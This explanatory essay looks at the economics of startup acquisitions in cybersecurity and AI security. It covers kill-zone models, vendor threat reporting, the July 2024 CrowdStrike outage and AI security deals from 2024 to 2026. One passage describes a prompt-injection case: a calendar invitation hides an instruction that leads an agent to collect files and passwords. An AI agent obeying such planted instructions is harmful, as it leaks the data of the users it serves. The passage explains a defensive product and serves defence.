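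Zingales, Kamepalli and Rajan, in *Kill Zone*, argue that customers can lower a startup's value by waiting for an incumbent to buy it. Suppose a company would spend $40,000 to install a startup's product that saves it $30,000 a year. If the product will stay separate for three years, the company gains $50,000 by installing it. But if the company expects its existing vendor to buy the startup and integrate the product within a year, it does better to wait. When many customers wait, the startup has fewer sales to show and the incumbent can buy it for less. Investors who foresee this may not fund the startup.

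Zingales and colleagues assume that switching products is a burden for customers and that a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Without these assumptions, customers would lose little by trying the startup's product straight away, and entry for buyout could work as Rasmusen described.

A purchase can also discourage startups that the incumbent did not buy. *Acquisition-induced kill zones* (Teh, Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models two startups, one of which the incumbent can buy. The other chooses between a product that competes directly and one that may avoid competition. If it competes and succeeds, the incumbent can respond by finishing the technology it bought. The incumbent would gain more from this than an independent startup would, and is also a tougher competitor.

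The cost of development then determines what the remaining startup does. If the cost is so high that the incumbent would not respond, the startup can safely compete. If the cost is somewhat lower, the incumbent would respond, so the startup avoids direct competition. If the cost is low, the startup's choice depends on how profitable each product would be. The incumbent may also leave the purchased technology unused until a competitor appears.

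Letina and colleagues also considered a second startup and expected their main result to hold. In their model, the incumbent buys a startup after its research has succeeded. Teh and colleagues instead assume that the purchase comes before development is complete, so it can still change what the other startup does. They argued in 2022 that entry for buyout may therefore not be a good defence of startup purchases. They now think the best policy for consumers may be to block some purchases and allow others.

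### What happened after technology companies bought startups

Evidence from technology companies supports parts of several models. Bottan and Gautier's count of discontinued products shows that closures are common but doesn't show what caused them. Teh and Wang cite a study of eight large deals that the European Commission had reviewed. The study found no evidence that the buyers had eliminated products or reduced competition. Those deals were important enough for a regulator to examine, so they may provide little evidence about purchases of small startups.

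*Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe, 2025) examined patenting in the fields of more than 1,000 startups that Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Facebook, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Qualcomm had bought. Patenting usually rose before the purchase and kept rising afterwards, mainly in fields where further purchases followed. The buyers therefore don't appear to have shut down whole fields of research, although a growing field may attract both patents and buyers.

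After a startup was bought, inventors cited its patents more than comparable ones, and the buyer's own citations did not account for the whole increase. The increase was smaller when the buyer kept more of the startup's employees. Ederer and colleagues suggest that people who leave take knowledge with them and use it elsewhere. On average, more than half of a startup's staff had left within three years of the purchase. In security, for example, Adallom's founders left Microsoft and started Wiz.

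However, most of the startups held no patents, so these results leave out much of their work. For example, a startup may improve a filter every week without ever applying for a patent.

An OECD study, *Acquisitions and their effect on start-up innovation*, is less encouraging. It covers 60 countries from 2001 to 2021 and finds that startups patented less after a purchase, with no corresponding increase at the buyer. The field could still keep growing while the startup's own projects decline, if former employees continue their research at other companies in the same field. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Slack Acquisitions* points out that a buyer can lose a startup's innovation this way without intending to kill it. It suggests that regulators ask whether the buyer has a credible plan to integrate, fund and develop the technology.

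The evidence on other startups is also mixed. Zingales and colleagues found that venture investment fell in sectors where Facebook and Google had made major purchases. That is consistent with a kill zone, but funding might also fall because the most promising startup in a sector has already sold. Ederer and colleagues cite research that found no sign that purchases by the largest technology companies kept other buyers out of the same category. Both findings could be true, since other companies may keep buying existing startups while investors fund fewer new ones.

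Regulators may soon give more weight to the benefits of a sale. The European Commission's draft merger guidelines include an "innovation shield", which would exempt startup purchases from intervention under certain conditions, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The EU's Draft Merger Guidelines and the "Innovation Shield"*. Entry for buyout is an argument for such an exemption. The work on kill zones suggests that regulators should also consider the startups that the buyer does not acquire.

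### Hiring the team

Some buyers mainly want a startup's employees. Facebook bought the file-sharing service Drop.io in 2010, promptly closed it and hired its chief executive. A company can also hire the staff without buying the startup, and may license the technology separately, as Apple did with WhyLabs. Critics see such deals as a way to avoid merger reviews. According to *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2025), Britain's competition authority investigated Microsoft's hiring of employees from the AI developer Inflection and treated the deal as a merger.

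Benkert and colleagues show that such a deal can waste talent even if the startup works in a different market. Suppose a startup is worth $10 million on its own. Vendor A could increase its profit by only $8 million with the startup's team, so buying it for $10 million would lose $2 million. But there is a 50% chance that A's competitor, vendor B, could make much better use of the team, and A would then lose $6 million in profit. The expected loss from doing nothing is $3 million, so A buys the startup, even though the team is least productive there.

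A company that buys software can license it to a competitor that would use it better, and both can profit, but it cannot license its employees in the same way. Talent hoarding is less likely if all the potential buyers bid at once or the startup has a strong bargaining position. Hoarding also requires at least two competing buyers, whereas worries about lost competition are usually greatest when there is only one incumbent.

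Benkert and colleagues found that a ban on buying startups for their teams has the most potential to help consumers when good matches between teams and buyers are moderately common. If good matches are rare, a company has little reason to buy a team just to keep it from a competitor, and if they are common, most buyers put the team to good use.

Hoarding can also lead to more layoffs when business worsens. Even without layoffs, the buyer may soon lose the team. Kim found in US Census data that employees who join through a startup purchase are significantly more likely to leave than ordinary hires, especially if they are highly paid. Their earlier careers help predict who will leave, and companies that buy many startups seem to get better at keeping people.

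### How far the models apply to AI security

The drug study supports asking of each purchase, as Bottan and Gautier did, whether the buyer already sold a similar product. A firewall vendor buying its first guardrail product has no guardrail sales to protect. If it later buys a second guardrail startup, it has more reason to close one of the products. But it may close one simply to avoid maintaining two, so overlap warrants a closer look without proving a killer acquisition.

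Entry for buyout also seems plausible, because incumbents have paid well for AI security startups and new ones keep appearing. Startups also face a realistic threat of being copied, since an incumbent can add a basic guardrail to its suite at little extra charge. Customers may wait for the suite's version, especially if their security staff have no time to install a separate product. But waiting is riskier in security than in many other markets because an attack may come in the meantime, so companies with the most to lose may still buy from startups.

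Most of these models treat an innovation as something a company either achieves or doesn't. A drug that works will usually keep working, but a guardrail becomes less effective as attackers adapt. A buyer could keep selling an acquired guardrail but do harm by cutting the research behind its updates, and a study that counts discontinued products would not detect this.

Several solutions are also more valuable in security than in Letina and colleagues' model, where only one approach works. Like Sybari's several antivirus engines, two prompt filters can each catch attacks that the other misses. If a vendor buys one filter and discontinues it, protection can therefore fall even if the other is just as good.

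The biggest difference is how much of the harm falls on people outside the market. These models generally measure companies' profits and the benefits to their customers. That covers most of the people affected by drugs, because the patients are the customers, but it can leave out nearly all of the harm in AI security. In Problem B, the rare disaster in the earlier example, customers bear a hundredth of the damage, and the models would count only that share. A convenience feature could then look more valuable than an invention that halved the danger.

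Leaving out third parties can also make purchases look worse than they are. If an incumbent installs a guardrail at thousands of companies, the guardrail may stop hijacked agents from sending fraudulent messages to strangers. A measure of consumer welfare doesn't count the benefit to those strangers, who don't pay for the product.

The prospect of a sale gives founders little reason to work on Problem B. An incumbent gains nothing from buying a solution it cannot sell, and a startup's bargaining power only determines its share of the gain. Higher prices for startups that solve ordinary customer problems may even draw researchers away from Problem B. Some founders may fund neglected research with the money from a sale, but the models don't cover this. If a law made customers liable for more of the damage, startups could develop a solution in the hope of selling it to an incumbent.

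## 2020 to 2024: studies and an outage show what fewer vendors cost

Activists and journalists are much like the outsiders in Problem B. Governments attack them with spyware and phishing, which can lead to prison or death, but few of them can pay for much protection. Security vendors publish free reports on some of the attacks they discover, and researchers have used these reports to check which victims get attention.

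### Attacks on people who buy no security

A threat report describes an attack in enough detail for other organisations to look for it. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) covers 700 public threat reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018. Vendors wrote 629 of them, and independent research centres wrote the other 71. Only 82 of the vendors' reports, or 13%, discussed an attack on civil society, which includes activists, journalists and charities. Of these, 22 made such an attack their main subject, and 30 mentioned one only in passing.

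The gap was wider for commercial spyware, which companies sell to governments for breaking into phones. Eight of the 629 vendor reports tracked its use against particular targets, and two of those eight mentioned civil society. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had documented the use of such spyware against civil society in 22 countries.

Vendors and independent centres also named different attackers. When vendors attributed an attack on civil society to a government, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centres more often named other governments, including those of Mexico and Ethiopia.

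Maschmeyer and colleagues attribute this to the reports' role as advertising. A vendor can't easily prove that its product works, so it shows its skill by explaining an impressive attack. An attack with an unusual technique, a prominent victim or a notorious attacker makes a better advertisement than a simple phishing email that fooled a small charity.

The reports on APT28, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence, fit this explanation. One vendor found that civil society made up 36% of the group's targets in a 2016 phishing campaign, second only to the military. Yet only 15 of the 57 vendor reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and two gave it priority. In another case, a Trend Micro report listed a web address containing "tibetnews" among a hacking group's technical traces but did not discuss attacks on Tibetans.

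Nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society, so the 13% can't be compared with the true figure. The independent centres also choose to study civil society, and Ronald Deibert, who co-wrote the study, directs Citizen Lab. Vendors may see fewer of these attacks because activists don't run their software. That would still be an effect of who pays, but a vendor could not correct it by choosing different subjects for its reports.

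These reports cover dozens of attackers and many competing vendors, so the neglect did not depend on a market with few sellers. More competition alone would probably not have ended it. The independent centres filled part of the gap because foundations and universities paid for their work.

### Two vendors, few shared findings

Vendors may also know more than they publish. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) examined the paid services of two leading vendors. Customers normally can't show these services to researchers, but one of the team was an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both. In the subscribers' reports, civil society was the third most common type of target, after government and finance. The category included international organisations, which have more money than most activists, but the result still suggests that vendors sometimes study attacks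 on civil society and tell only their subscribers. Leading services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, so the victims are unlikely to see those reports.

The study's main purpose was to measure how much the two vendors' findings overlapped. It compared their indicators, which are internet addresses, domain names and fingerprints of malicious files that have appeared in attacks. Customers can block these or search their own records for them.

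Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 hacking groups. On average, only 2.8% of the internet addresses, 4.0% of the domain names and 2.5% of the file fingerprints listed for a group appeared in both vendors' data. The highest overlap for any group was 21%. When both vendors did list the same item, one typically listed it more than a month after the other.

An invented example shows why low overlap is worrying. Suppose two vendors each list 100 of a group's servers, with eight servers on both lists. Together they have found 192 servers, about 4% of which are shared. If each vendor finds servers at random, vendor B has probably found about 8% of all the group's servers, because it has found eight of the 100 on vendor A's list. The group would then have about 1,250 servers, and the two vendors together would have found only 15% of them. If B closes, 92 servers disappear from view.

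Real vendors don't search at random. They have different customers in different countries, and an attacker may use new servers for each victim. Two vendors could understand the same group well but list different servers, and the estimate of 1,250 would then be too high. Bouwman and colleagues matched the vendors' different names for each group using a public list, which may contain mistakes. They saw only the topics one organisation subscribed to, and they left out a bulk feed that one of the vendors sold. Some of the unshared items may have been false alarms.

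Even if different customers explain the low overlap between vendors' findings, losing a vendor would still mean losing its view of its customers' networks. A purchase can avoid that loss if the buyer keeps both vendors' sensors and analysts. The buyer can then give all its customers both sets of findings, so they see more than before.

Vendors could get much of this benefit by sharing data without merging, as Bouwman and colleagues recommended. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat studied a community that formed to share threat information during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its focus on the pandemic helped it find domains that general services had missed. Only 25.1% of the pandemic-related domains were already in existing systems when the community listed them, compared with 58.4% of all the domains it listed.

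Customers may not notice when a vendor's coverage gets worse. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid services. They worried more about false alarms, which waste analysts' time, than about missed attacks, and most judged a service by experience and instinct. An acquirer that closed one of two sources could therefore save money without losing many of these customers, especially if the remaining source raised fewer false alarms.

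### How much a second detector adds

The same question arises for software that blocks attacks. Suppose a company faces 1,000 attacks and blocks anything flagged by either of two detectors, each of which misses 20% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the second detector catches 80% of the 200 attacks that get past the first, so only 40 succeed. Replacing both with one product of the same quality would let 200 succeed, five times as many.

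Detectors that learn from the same data will share some errors. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 attacks are unlike anything in a collection of samples that both vendors use, so both products miss them. Each product also independently misses 100 of the other 900 attacks. About 11 of those get past both products, bringing the total to 111. Dropping one product now raises the number of missed attacks from 111 to 200, a factor of 1.8. If the products share all their errors, dropping one doesn't change the number. Two guardrails trained on the same public list of prompt injections could have this weakness even if competing companies sell them.

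In 2008, *CloudAV*, by Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, measured the effect with real antivirus products. It tested ten products on 7,220 malicious programs collected over roughly the previous year, and calculated the average result for every possible combination of the products. The results for malware less than a week old were as follows.

| Antivirus products used together | Share of malware missed |
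|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 3 | 15.2% |
| 5 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 5.6% |

All ten products together missed about one program in 18. If their errors had been independent, two products would have missed about 16% on average, and all ten fewer than one program in 10,000. Much of the new malware was therefore hard for every vendor to detect. A second product still helped a lot, since one product missed 1.8 times as many programs as two did, the same ratio as in the example with shared samples.

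The quality of the products mattered as well as the number. The best single product caught 78.6% of the new malware, while the weakest group of three caught 69.1%. An acquisition can therefore improve protection if it replaces several weak detectors with a strong one. But today's best product may not be the best against next year's attacks, and using several gives a customer some protection against a bad choice.

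Using several detectors has drawbacks. The company pays for more licences, and if each of two products wrongly blocks a different 1% of harmless files, together they block 2%. The study tested files from 2006 and 2007, before most products relied heavily on watching how programs behave, so its percentages are out of date. Its broader finding, that products share errors and each added product helps less, is more likely to still hold.

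### When a large company protects a few people

Some of the best protection for rare victims has come from very large companies. In 2022 Apple introduced Lockdown Mode, a free setting for people who might face commercial spyware. It blocks most types of message attachment, FaceTime calls from strangers and some complex web features, which makes the phone less convenient but gives attackers fewer flaws to exploit. In April 2023 Citizen Lab described a recent spyware attack that it had not seen succeed against any phone in Lockdown Mode.

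Apple also warns people when it believes such spyware has targeted them. It began sending these warnings in November 2021 and had reached users in more than 150 countries by 2024. Activists in Thailand who received some of the first warnings contacted researchers, and Citizen Lab and its Thai partners then identified at least 30 victims of the Pegasus spyware there.

Google's Advanced Protection Program, launched in 2017, is free to anyone with a Google account. It requires a passkey or physical security key, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to sign in, and it restricts which apps can read the user's data. Google's Project Shield protects news and human rights websites from floods of traffic meant to knock them offline. Microsoft launched AccountGuard in 2018 to warn political campaigns about attacks by governments on their accounts, and extended it to human rights groups in 2020.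 It costs nothing extra, but only organisations that use Microsoft's services can get it.

Size helps in two ways here. A feature that costs $20 million to build costs a company with a billion users two cents per user, and the company may be glad to spend that on its reputation even if only a few thousand people need the feature. The company also controls the product under attack. For example, only Apple can change how an iPhone opens a message, though a startup can sell an activist advice or a scanner.

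That control comes from owning the phone's operating system, and a firewall vendor doesn't gain similar control by buying a guardrail startup. An AI developer that buys one is better placed, because it can change both the model and the filter around it.

Independent researchers are still needed even when a large company does this well. Apple's warning does not identify the attacker, and Apple refers recipients to a helpline run by the nonprofit Access Now. Citizen Lab has also found attacks that used flaws unknown to Apple against individual activists, and Apple then fixed those flaws for all iPhone users.

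### The update of 19 July 2024

When many customers depend on one vendor, they share its mistakes. CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for suspicious behaviour. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel and loads early in startup, so that it can stop malware that runs before other programs. Several times a day, CrowdStrike also sends out small files of detection rules that let Falcon recognise new attacks without a change to its code.

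CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files crashed Windows:

1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to detect the misuse of named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition of this type listed 21 pieces of information that a rule could check, but Falcon's code supplied only 20.
2. The rules that CrowdStrike used in testing accepted any value for the 21st item. So did the first rules it sent to customers. Falcon never had to read the missing item, and nothing went wrong.
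3. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a specific value for the 21st item. Its checking program approved them because it also assumed that Falcon would supply 21.
4. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read the 21st item and went past the end of the list into memory it should not have touched. It lacked a check that would have stopped this.
5. Because the error happened in the kernel, Windows itself crashed. A similar error in an ordinary program would usually have closed only that program.

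CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it at 05:27, according to its *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024). But a computer that crashed each time it started often could not download the replacement, so staff had to go from machine to machine deleting the file by hand. By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online.

Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's update had hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, TechTarget reported. The affected devices included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet measurements to detect disruption at 759 US hospitals. The disruption affected nearly 1,100 services, although 58.5% of these either had no direct clinical use or were impossible to classify.

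The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, at $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) gives these figures for individual sectors:

| Sector | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Healthcare | $1.938 billion |
| Banking | $1.149 billion |
| Airlines | About $860 million |
| Manufacturing | $36 million |

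Six airlines lost an average of $143 million each, while 130 manufacturers together lost less than a third as much as the average airline. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the total losses. The estimate comes from a model, and Parametrix sells insurance against outages, so it had some incentive to produce a large figure. But the estimate leaves out losses to smaller companies and to patients and passengers who had never chosen CrowdStrike.

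### What customers did next

Few customers seem to have left. Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, and the industry association Bitkom surveyed 331 German companies affected by the outage. Bitkom's *Crowdstrike* (2024) reports that 62% had their own computers go down and 48% were affected through suppliers, customers or partners. Almost half had to stop operating for a time, but most thought IT outages were unavoidable, according to Bitkom and BSI's *CrowdStrike* (2024).

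Jones (2024) reported that, two months after the outage, 4% of the surveyed companies had replaced their security products and another 6% planned to. One in five intended to change how they chose vendors. It isn't clear how many of the replaced products were CrowdStrike's, and BSI warned that the survey was not representative, according to Help Net Security's *Organizations are changing cybersecurity providers in wake of Crowdstrike outage* (2024).

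CrowdStrike told investors that it had kept about 97% of its existing subscription revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2024, slightly less than before the outage. It had offered customers extra products and more flexible contracts as compensation. Customers who began using the extra products would have found it harder to leave later, so the outage may have increased some companies' dependence on CrowdStrike.

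Staying could still be sensible, because replacing security software on thousands of computers is expensive and leaves gaps during the switch, and another vendor might make a similar mistake. But if customers rarely leave after an accident this large, the risk of losing them gives vendors only a modest reason to spend more on preventing the next one.

### Market share and release practice

CrowdStrike could have prevented most of the damage, even with the same number of customers, by sending the file to a small group first and waiting to see whether their computers crashed. Instead, it sent the file to everyone at once. Suppose one vendor protects 10 million computers and another protects 1 million, and both produce an update that crashes every computer that installs it. If the large vendor tries the update on 1% of its customers' computers and then stops, 100,000 crash, compared with 1 million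 if the small vendor sends it to everyone.

Precautions such as gradual release can miss faults that appear only on a certain date and attackers who wait before acting. When these precautions fail, the vendor's market share determines how much damage can follow. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Nothing crashed, so a gradual release would have given little warning.

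A vendor's average market share can also understate the damage its failure could do. CrowdStrike had only 15% of its market in 2023 but said it worked with 298 of the Fortune 500, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The outage disrupted all six Fortune 500 airlines. Passengers have a much harder time rebooking with another airline when several stop flying on the same morning than when only one does.

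Splitting the market among several equally careless vendors would make it less likely that everything fails at once, as the 2003 monoculture paper argued, but it would not reduce the average number of crashed computers. Smaller vendors might also have less money for testing, which would offset some of the gain.

Differences between operating systems limited the damage in July 2024, because CrowdStrike's faulty file did not affect Mac or Linux computers. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) attributes the relatively light effect on software companies to their use of Linux for cloud services. Of more than 6,000 technology companies that Parametrix monitored, 700 reported an interruption that day, compared with about 300 on a normal working day. Some earlier outages had affected more than 1,000, so CrowdStrike was not the only supplier that many companies depended on.

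The outage is evidence about concentration more than about acquisitions. CrowdStrike had built Falcon itself and won most of its customers by selling it, so blocking purchases of startups would not have prevented the outage. A company that buys several startups creates a similar risk if it moves their customers onto one product with one update system. It can also reduce the risk if its testing is better than the startups'.

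### Testing and kernel access after the outage

CrowdStrike added the missing checks within weeks and began testing rules with a specific value in every field. It also started releasing rules in stages, hired two outside firms to review Falcon's code, and gave customers more control over when they received new rules. Falcon keeps working when a customer pauses these updates, but it becomes less effective over time, according to CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage*. A hospital that waits a day can avoid a bad update only if other customers install it first and discover the fault, and it spends that day without the newest protection.

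Microsoft met security vendors in September 2024 to discuss safer updates and doing more of their work outside the kernel. It later required vendors in its antivirus partner programme to release updates gradually, watch for problems and test their incident response plans. These rules address the poor release practice behind the outage and apply to small vendors as well as large ones.

In July 2025 Microsoft gave some partners an early version of a Windows platform that lets security products run outside the kernel. An error like CrowdStrike's would be much less likely to crash the whole computer there. That November Microsoft described similar plans for other drivers and expected the amount of third-party code in the kernel to fall over the coming years.

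Moving security products out of the kernel will be difficult. CrowdStrike wrote in August 2024 that Windows needed significant work before a strong security product could run without any kernel driver. ESET, another security vendor, said kernel access had to remain an option.

Vendors were also wary because Microsoft sells a competing product. As in the PatchGuard dispute, they would depend on Microsoft to build the interfaces they needed. An equal-access rule like the one in the 2009 undertaking would be useful again if most products leave the kernel.

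Equal access would not make the products independent, though. If they all monitor a computer through the same Microsoft interface, an attack that the interface fails to report will get past all of them. Such attacks would add to the 100 that both products miss in the two-detector example, so buying a second product would help less than it does now.

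## 2024 to 2026: who bought the AI security startups

In August 2024, Cisco announced that it would buy Robust Intelligence. The startup sold automated tests that attacked companies' AI models to find weaknesses, as well as a filter for prompts and answers. Cisco used the technology in AI Defense, a product it introduced in January 2025. Forrester estimates that Cisco paid about $500 million.

The next big purchase came in April 2025, when Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy Protect AI. At least eight other vendors bought AI security startups before the end of that year.

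### The purchases of 2024 and 2025

| Buyer | Startup | Announced | Price | Main problem | Product it joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | August 2024 | About $500 million (estimate) | Testing and filtering models | AI Defense |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | April 2025 | $650 million (reported) | Scanning and testing models | Prisma AIRS |
| Tenable | Apex Security | May 2025 | About $105 million (reported) | Staff's use of AI tools | Tenable's risk management suite |
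| Snyk | Invariant Labs | June 2025 | Undisclosed | Agents' actions and tools | Snyk's suite for software developers |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | August 2025 | About $250 million (reported) | Staff's use of AI tools | SentinelOne's Singularity suite |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | September 2025 | $300 million to $350 million (reported) | Staff's use of AI tools | Cato's network security suite |
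| F5 | CalypsoAI | 11 September 2025 | $180 million (disclosed) | Testing and filtering models | F5's application security suite |
| Check Point | Lakera | September 2025 | About $300 million (reported) | Filtering prompts | Check Point AI Guardrails |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | September 2025 | $260 million (reported) | Filtering prompts | Falcon |
| Zscaler | SPLX | November 2025 | Undisclosed | Red teaming | Zscaler's Zero Trust Exchange |

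The prices are from Forrester's list. The $650 million for Protect AI is approximate because press accounts disagree on the price. Palo Alto Networks completed that purchase in July 2025, according to RTTNews' *Palo Alto Networks Finalizes Acquisition Of Protect AI* (2025). It planned to use the startup's staff and technology for scanning models, red teaming and securing agents, among other things.

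Accounts also differ on the date of the CalypsoAI deal, but F5 announced it on 11 September, according to its regulatory filing (F5, 2025). CalypsoAI was founded in 2018 and had raised more than $40 million, according to F5's press release. F5 therefore paid up to four and a half times what investors had put in.

Four of the ten purchases came in September 2025, for more than $1 billion in total. This timing fits Forrester's view that no large vendor wanted to be the only one with nothing to sell in AI security. Most of these deals were probably not killer acquisitions, since few of the vendors had a competing product to protect.

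### The purchases of 2026

Several of the same vendors bought again in 2026. In the table below, deals without an exact date come last, and a dash means no price is listed.

| Buyer | Startup | Announced | Price | Main problem | Product it joined or will join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varonis | AllTrue.ai | February 2026 | $150 million (reported) | Monitoring AI systems | Varonis's data security suite |
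| Check Point | Cyata | 12 February 2026 | – | Finding and controlling agents | Check Point's AI security suite |
| Proofpoint | Acuvity | 12 February 2026 | – | Staff's use of AI tools | Proofpoint's suite |
| Palo Alto Networks | Koi | 17 February 2026 | $400 million (reported) | Agents and their tools on staff computers | Prisma AIRS and Cortex XDR |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | March 2026 | – | Red teaming | Frontier |
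| Akamai | LayerX | May 2026 | About $205 million (disclosed) | Staff's use of AI tools | Akamai's access control products |
| CrowdStrike | Fiddler | 3 November 2026 | About $400 million (reported) | Recording and checking agents' behaviour | Falcon |
| CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | 3 November 2026 | About $100 million (reported) | Red teaming | Falcon Guardian |
| F5 | Zenity | 3 December 2026 | About $700 million (disclosed) | Agents' permissions and actions | F5's security and networking suite |
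| F5 | SurePath AI | 2026 | – | Staff's use of AI tools | F5 AI Security Platform |
| Cisco | Galileo | 2026 | – | Recording and evaluating AI systems | Cisco's suite |
| Cisco | Astrix | 2026 | – | Agents' accounts and keys | Cisco's suite |
| SailPoint | Entro | 2026 | – | Agents' accounts and keys | SailPoint's identity suite |
| Anaconda | Enkrypt | 2026 | – | Testing and filtering models | Anaconda's AI development suite |
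| Fortinet | Virtue AI | 2026 | – | Testing and filtering models | Fortinet's suite |

The exact February dates come from Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the prices of AllTrue.ai and Koi from SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026), and the price Akamai paid from Palmer's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026). Security World Market's *F5 acquires Surepath AI and launches AI security platform* reports the SurePath deal. According to Deutscher's *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported a combined price of $495 million for CrowdStrike's two startups, about four-fifths of it for Fiddler.

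Astrix and Entro manage the accounts and keys that programs use to sign in to other systems. An agent that books travel, for example, may hold one key for the company's calendar and another for its payment system. If the company stops using the agent but forgets to cancel the keys, anyone who finds the payment key can still spend the company's money.

The table leaves out companies whose products mainly control people's access. Cisco bought one such company, WideField, in 2026. CrowdStrike agreed to pay about $740 million for another, SGNL, which manages access for both people and AI systems, according to *CrowdStrike Acquires SGNL for $740M to Enhance AI Identity Security*.

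Some of the deals in the table have not closed. F5 needs regulators' approval to buy Zenity and expects to complete the purchase by the end of March 2027. As of the start of November, CrowdStrike had only announced plans to buy Fiddler and Dreadnode.

### What F5 is paying for Zenity

Zenity is the most expensive startup in either table. F5 put the price at about $700 million, while Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026) reports $750 million in cash and $150 million in shares. According to EconoTimes' *F5 Plans to Acquire Zenity for Approximately $700 Million* (2026), F5's figure assumes that Zenity has no cash or debt, and F5 will also provide shares to retain employees. Those shares, plus a payment for the cash Zenity holds, could explain the $200 million difference.

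*F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that F5 expects Zenity to add $20 million to its sales in the fiscal year ending in September 2027. If the deal closes by the end of March, the $20 million will cover at least six months, so Zenity's annual sales would be at most $40 million. F5 would then be paying $700 million for the company, at least 17 times its annual sales. F5 also cut its profit forecast for the year by 4.1% and doesn't expect its margins to grow again until fiscal 2029. Until F5 recovers what it spent, Zenity's managers may find it hard to defend work that brings in no customers.

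F5's technical reason for buying Zenity is that a filter can miss an attack in which every request looks normal. *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026) describes F5's example of a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction to collect files and passwords. An agent reads the invitation as part of its job and follows the instruction. Kunal Anand, F5's chief product officer, wrote that "a perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action." A filter that only checks permissions lets every request in this attack through, because the agent has permission to open each file.

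Zenity records what each agent is for, which tools it has and what data it handles. It can then detect, for instance, that an agent meant only to read a database can also change it. When an agent breaks one of the customer's rules, Zenity blocks the action or shuts the agent down, depending on how serious the violation is.

Its weakness is that it relies on connections to the platforms where agents run, and the platforms' operators decide how much control to allow. Cloud access security brokers had the same problem with cloud providers' APIs. F5's products can block traffic between an agent and other systems without the operators' permission, but they lack information about what the agent is supposed to be doing. F5 hopes the combined products will cover each other's gaps.

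### From filtering prompts to governing agents

Counting the startups by their main problem shows how the vendors' interests changed.

| Main problem | Startups, 2024–2025 | Known prices | Startups, 2026 | Known prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, scanning and filtering models | 6 | $1.89 billion | 4 | $0.10 billion |
| Staff's use of AI tools | 3 | About $0.68 billion | 3 | $0.21 billion |
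| Agents' access and actions | 1 | None | 5 | $1.10 billion |
| Recording and monitoring AI systems | 0 | None | 3 | $0.55 billion |

In 2024 and 2025, almost three-quarters of the known spending went to startups that tested, scanned or filtered models and prompts. In 2026, startups that controlled agents or recorded what AI systems did made up just over half of the deals and about 84% of the known spending.

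The spending figures for 2026 are less reliable, because nine of the 15 deals have no listed price and Zenity alone accounts for more than a third of the total. The count also depends on how one classifies startups with more than one kind of product. Lakera's guardrails covered agents as well as models, and Protect AI's products included some agent security. If both move to the row for agents, that row hardly changes, from three of the ten startups in the earlier period to five of the 15 in 2026. The shift is then visible only if the monitoring startups are included, which brings the 2026 total to eight.

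Once customers became interested in agents, vendors also had a commercial reason to describe older products in those terms. Dreadnode, for example, applies red teaming, an established method, to agents and the servers that provide their tools. But the new purchases added some abilities that a prompt filter lacks, such as finding forgotten keys and counting the agents a company's staff have installed.

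This change brought the vendors closer to some AI safety problems, because a product that compares an agent's actions with its assigned task can catch the agent's own mistakes as well as hijackings. But the customer decides what the task is. If a company instructs an agent to send misleading offers to thousands of people, the agent's actions match its task, and the comparison gives no grounds for stopping them.

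The tables are better evidence of what vendors thought they could sell and did not already have than of how much research each problem received. A large company can work on a problem for years without buying a startup, and OpenAI may have bought Promptfoo mainly for a product it needed in its own business.

### CrowdStrike's agreement to buy Zscaler

On 23 November 2026, CrowdStrike announced an agreement to buy Zscaler for about $43.9 billion in shares, almost ten times the combined known prices of all the startups in the tables. Zscaler inspects connections between a company's users, programs and agents and the services they use. Its method, called zero trust, checks whether a person or program is allowed to use a particular resource, rather than trusting everything inside the office network.

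CrowdStrike's planned purchase of Zscaler would be the largest ever of a company that sells only cybersecurity, according to *CrowdStrike To Acquire Zscaler In $43.9B Blockbuster Cybersecurity Deal* (Alspach, 2026). It would exceed Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz, which closed in March 2026. Zscaler's shareholders would receive 1.135 CrowdStrike shares for each of theirs. At the prices before the announcement, that was worth $260.41, about 34% more than a Zscaler share. If CrowdStrike's share price fell by 20%, the deal would be worth about $35 billion.

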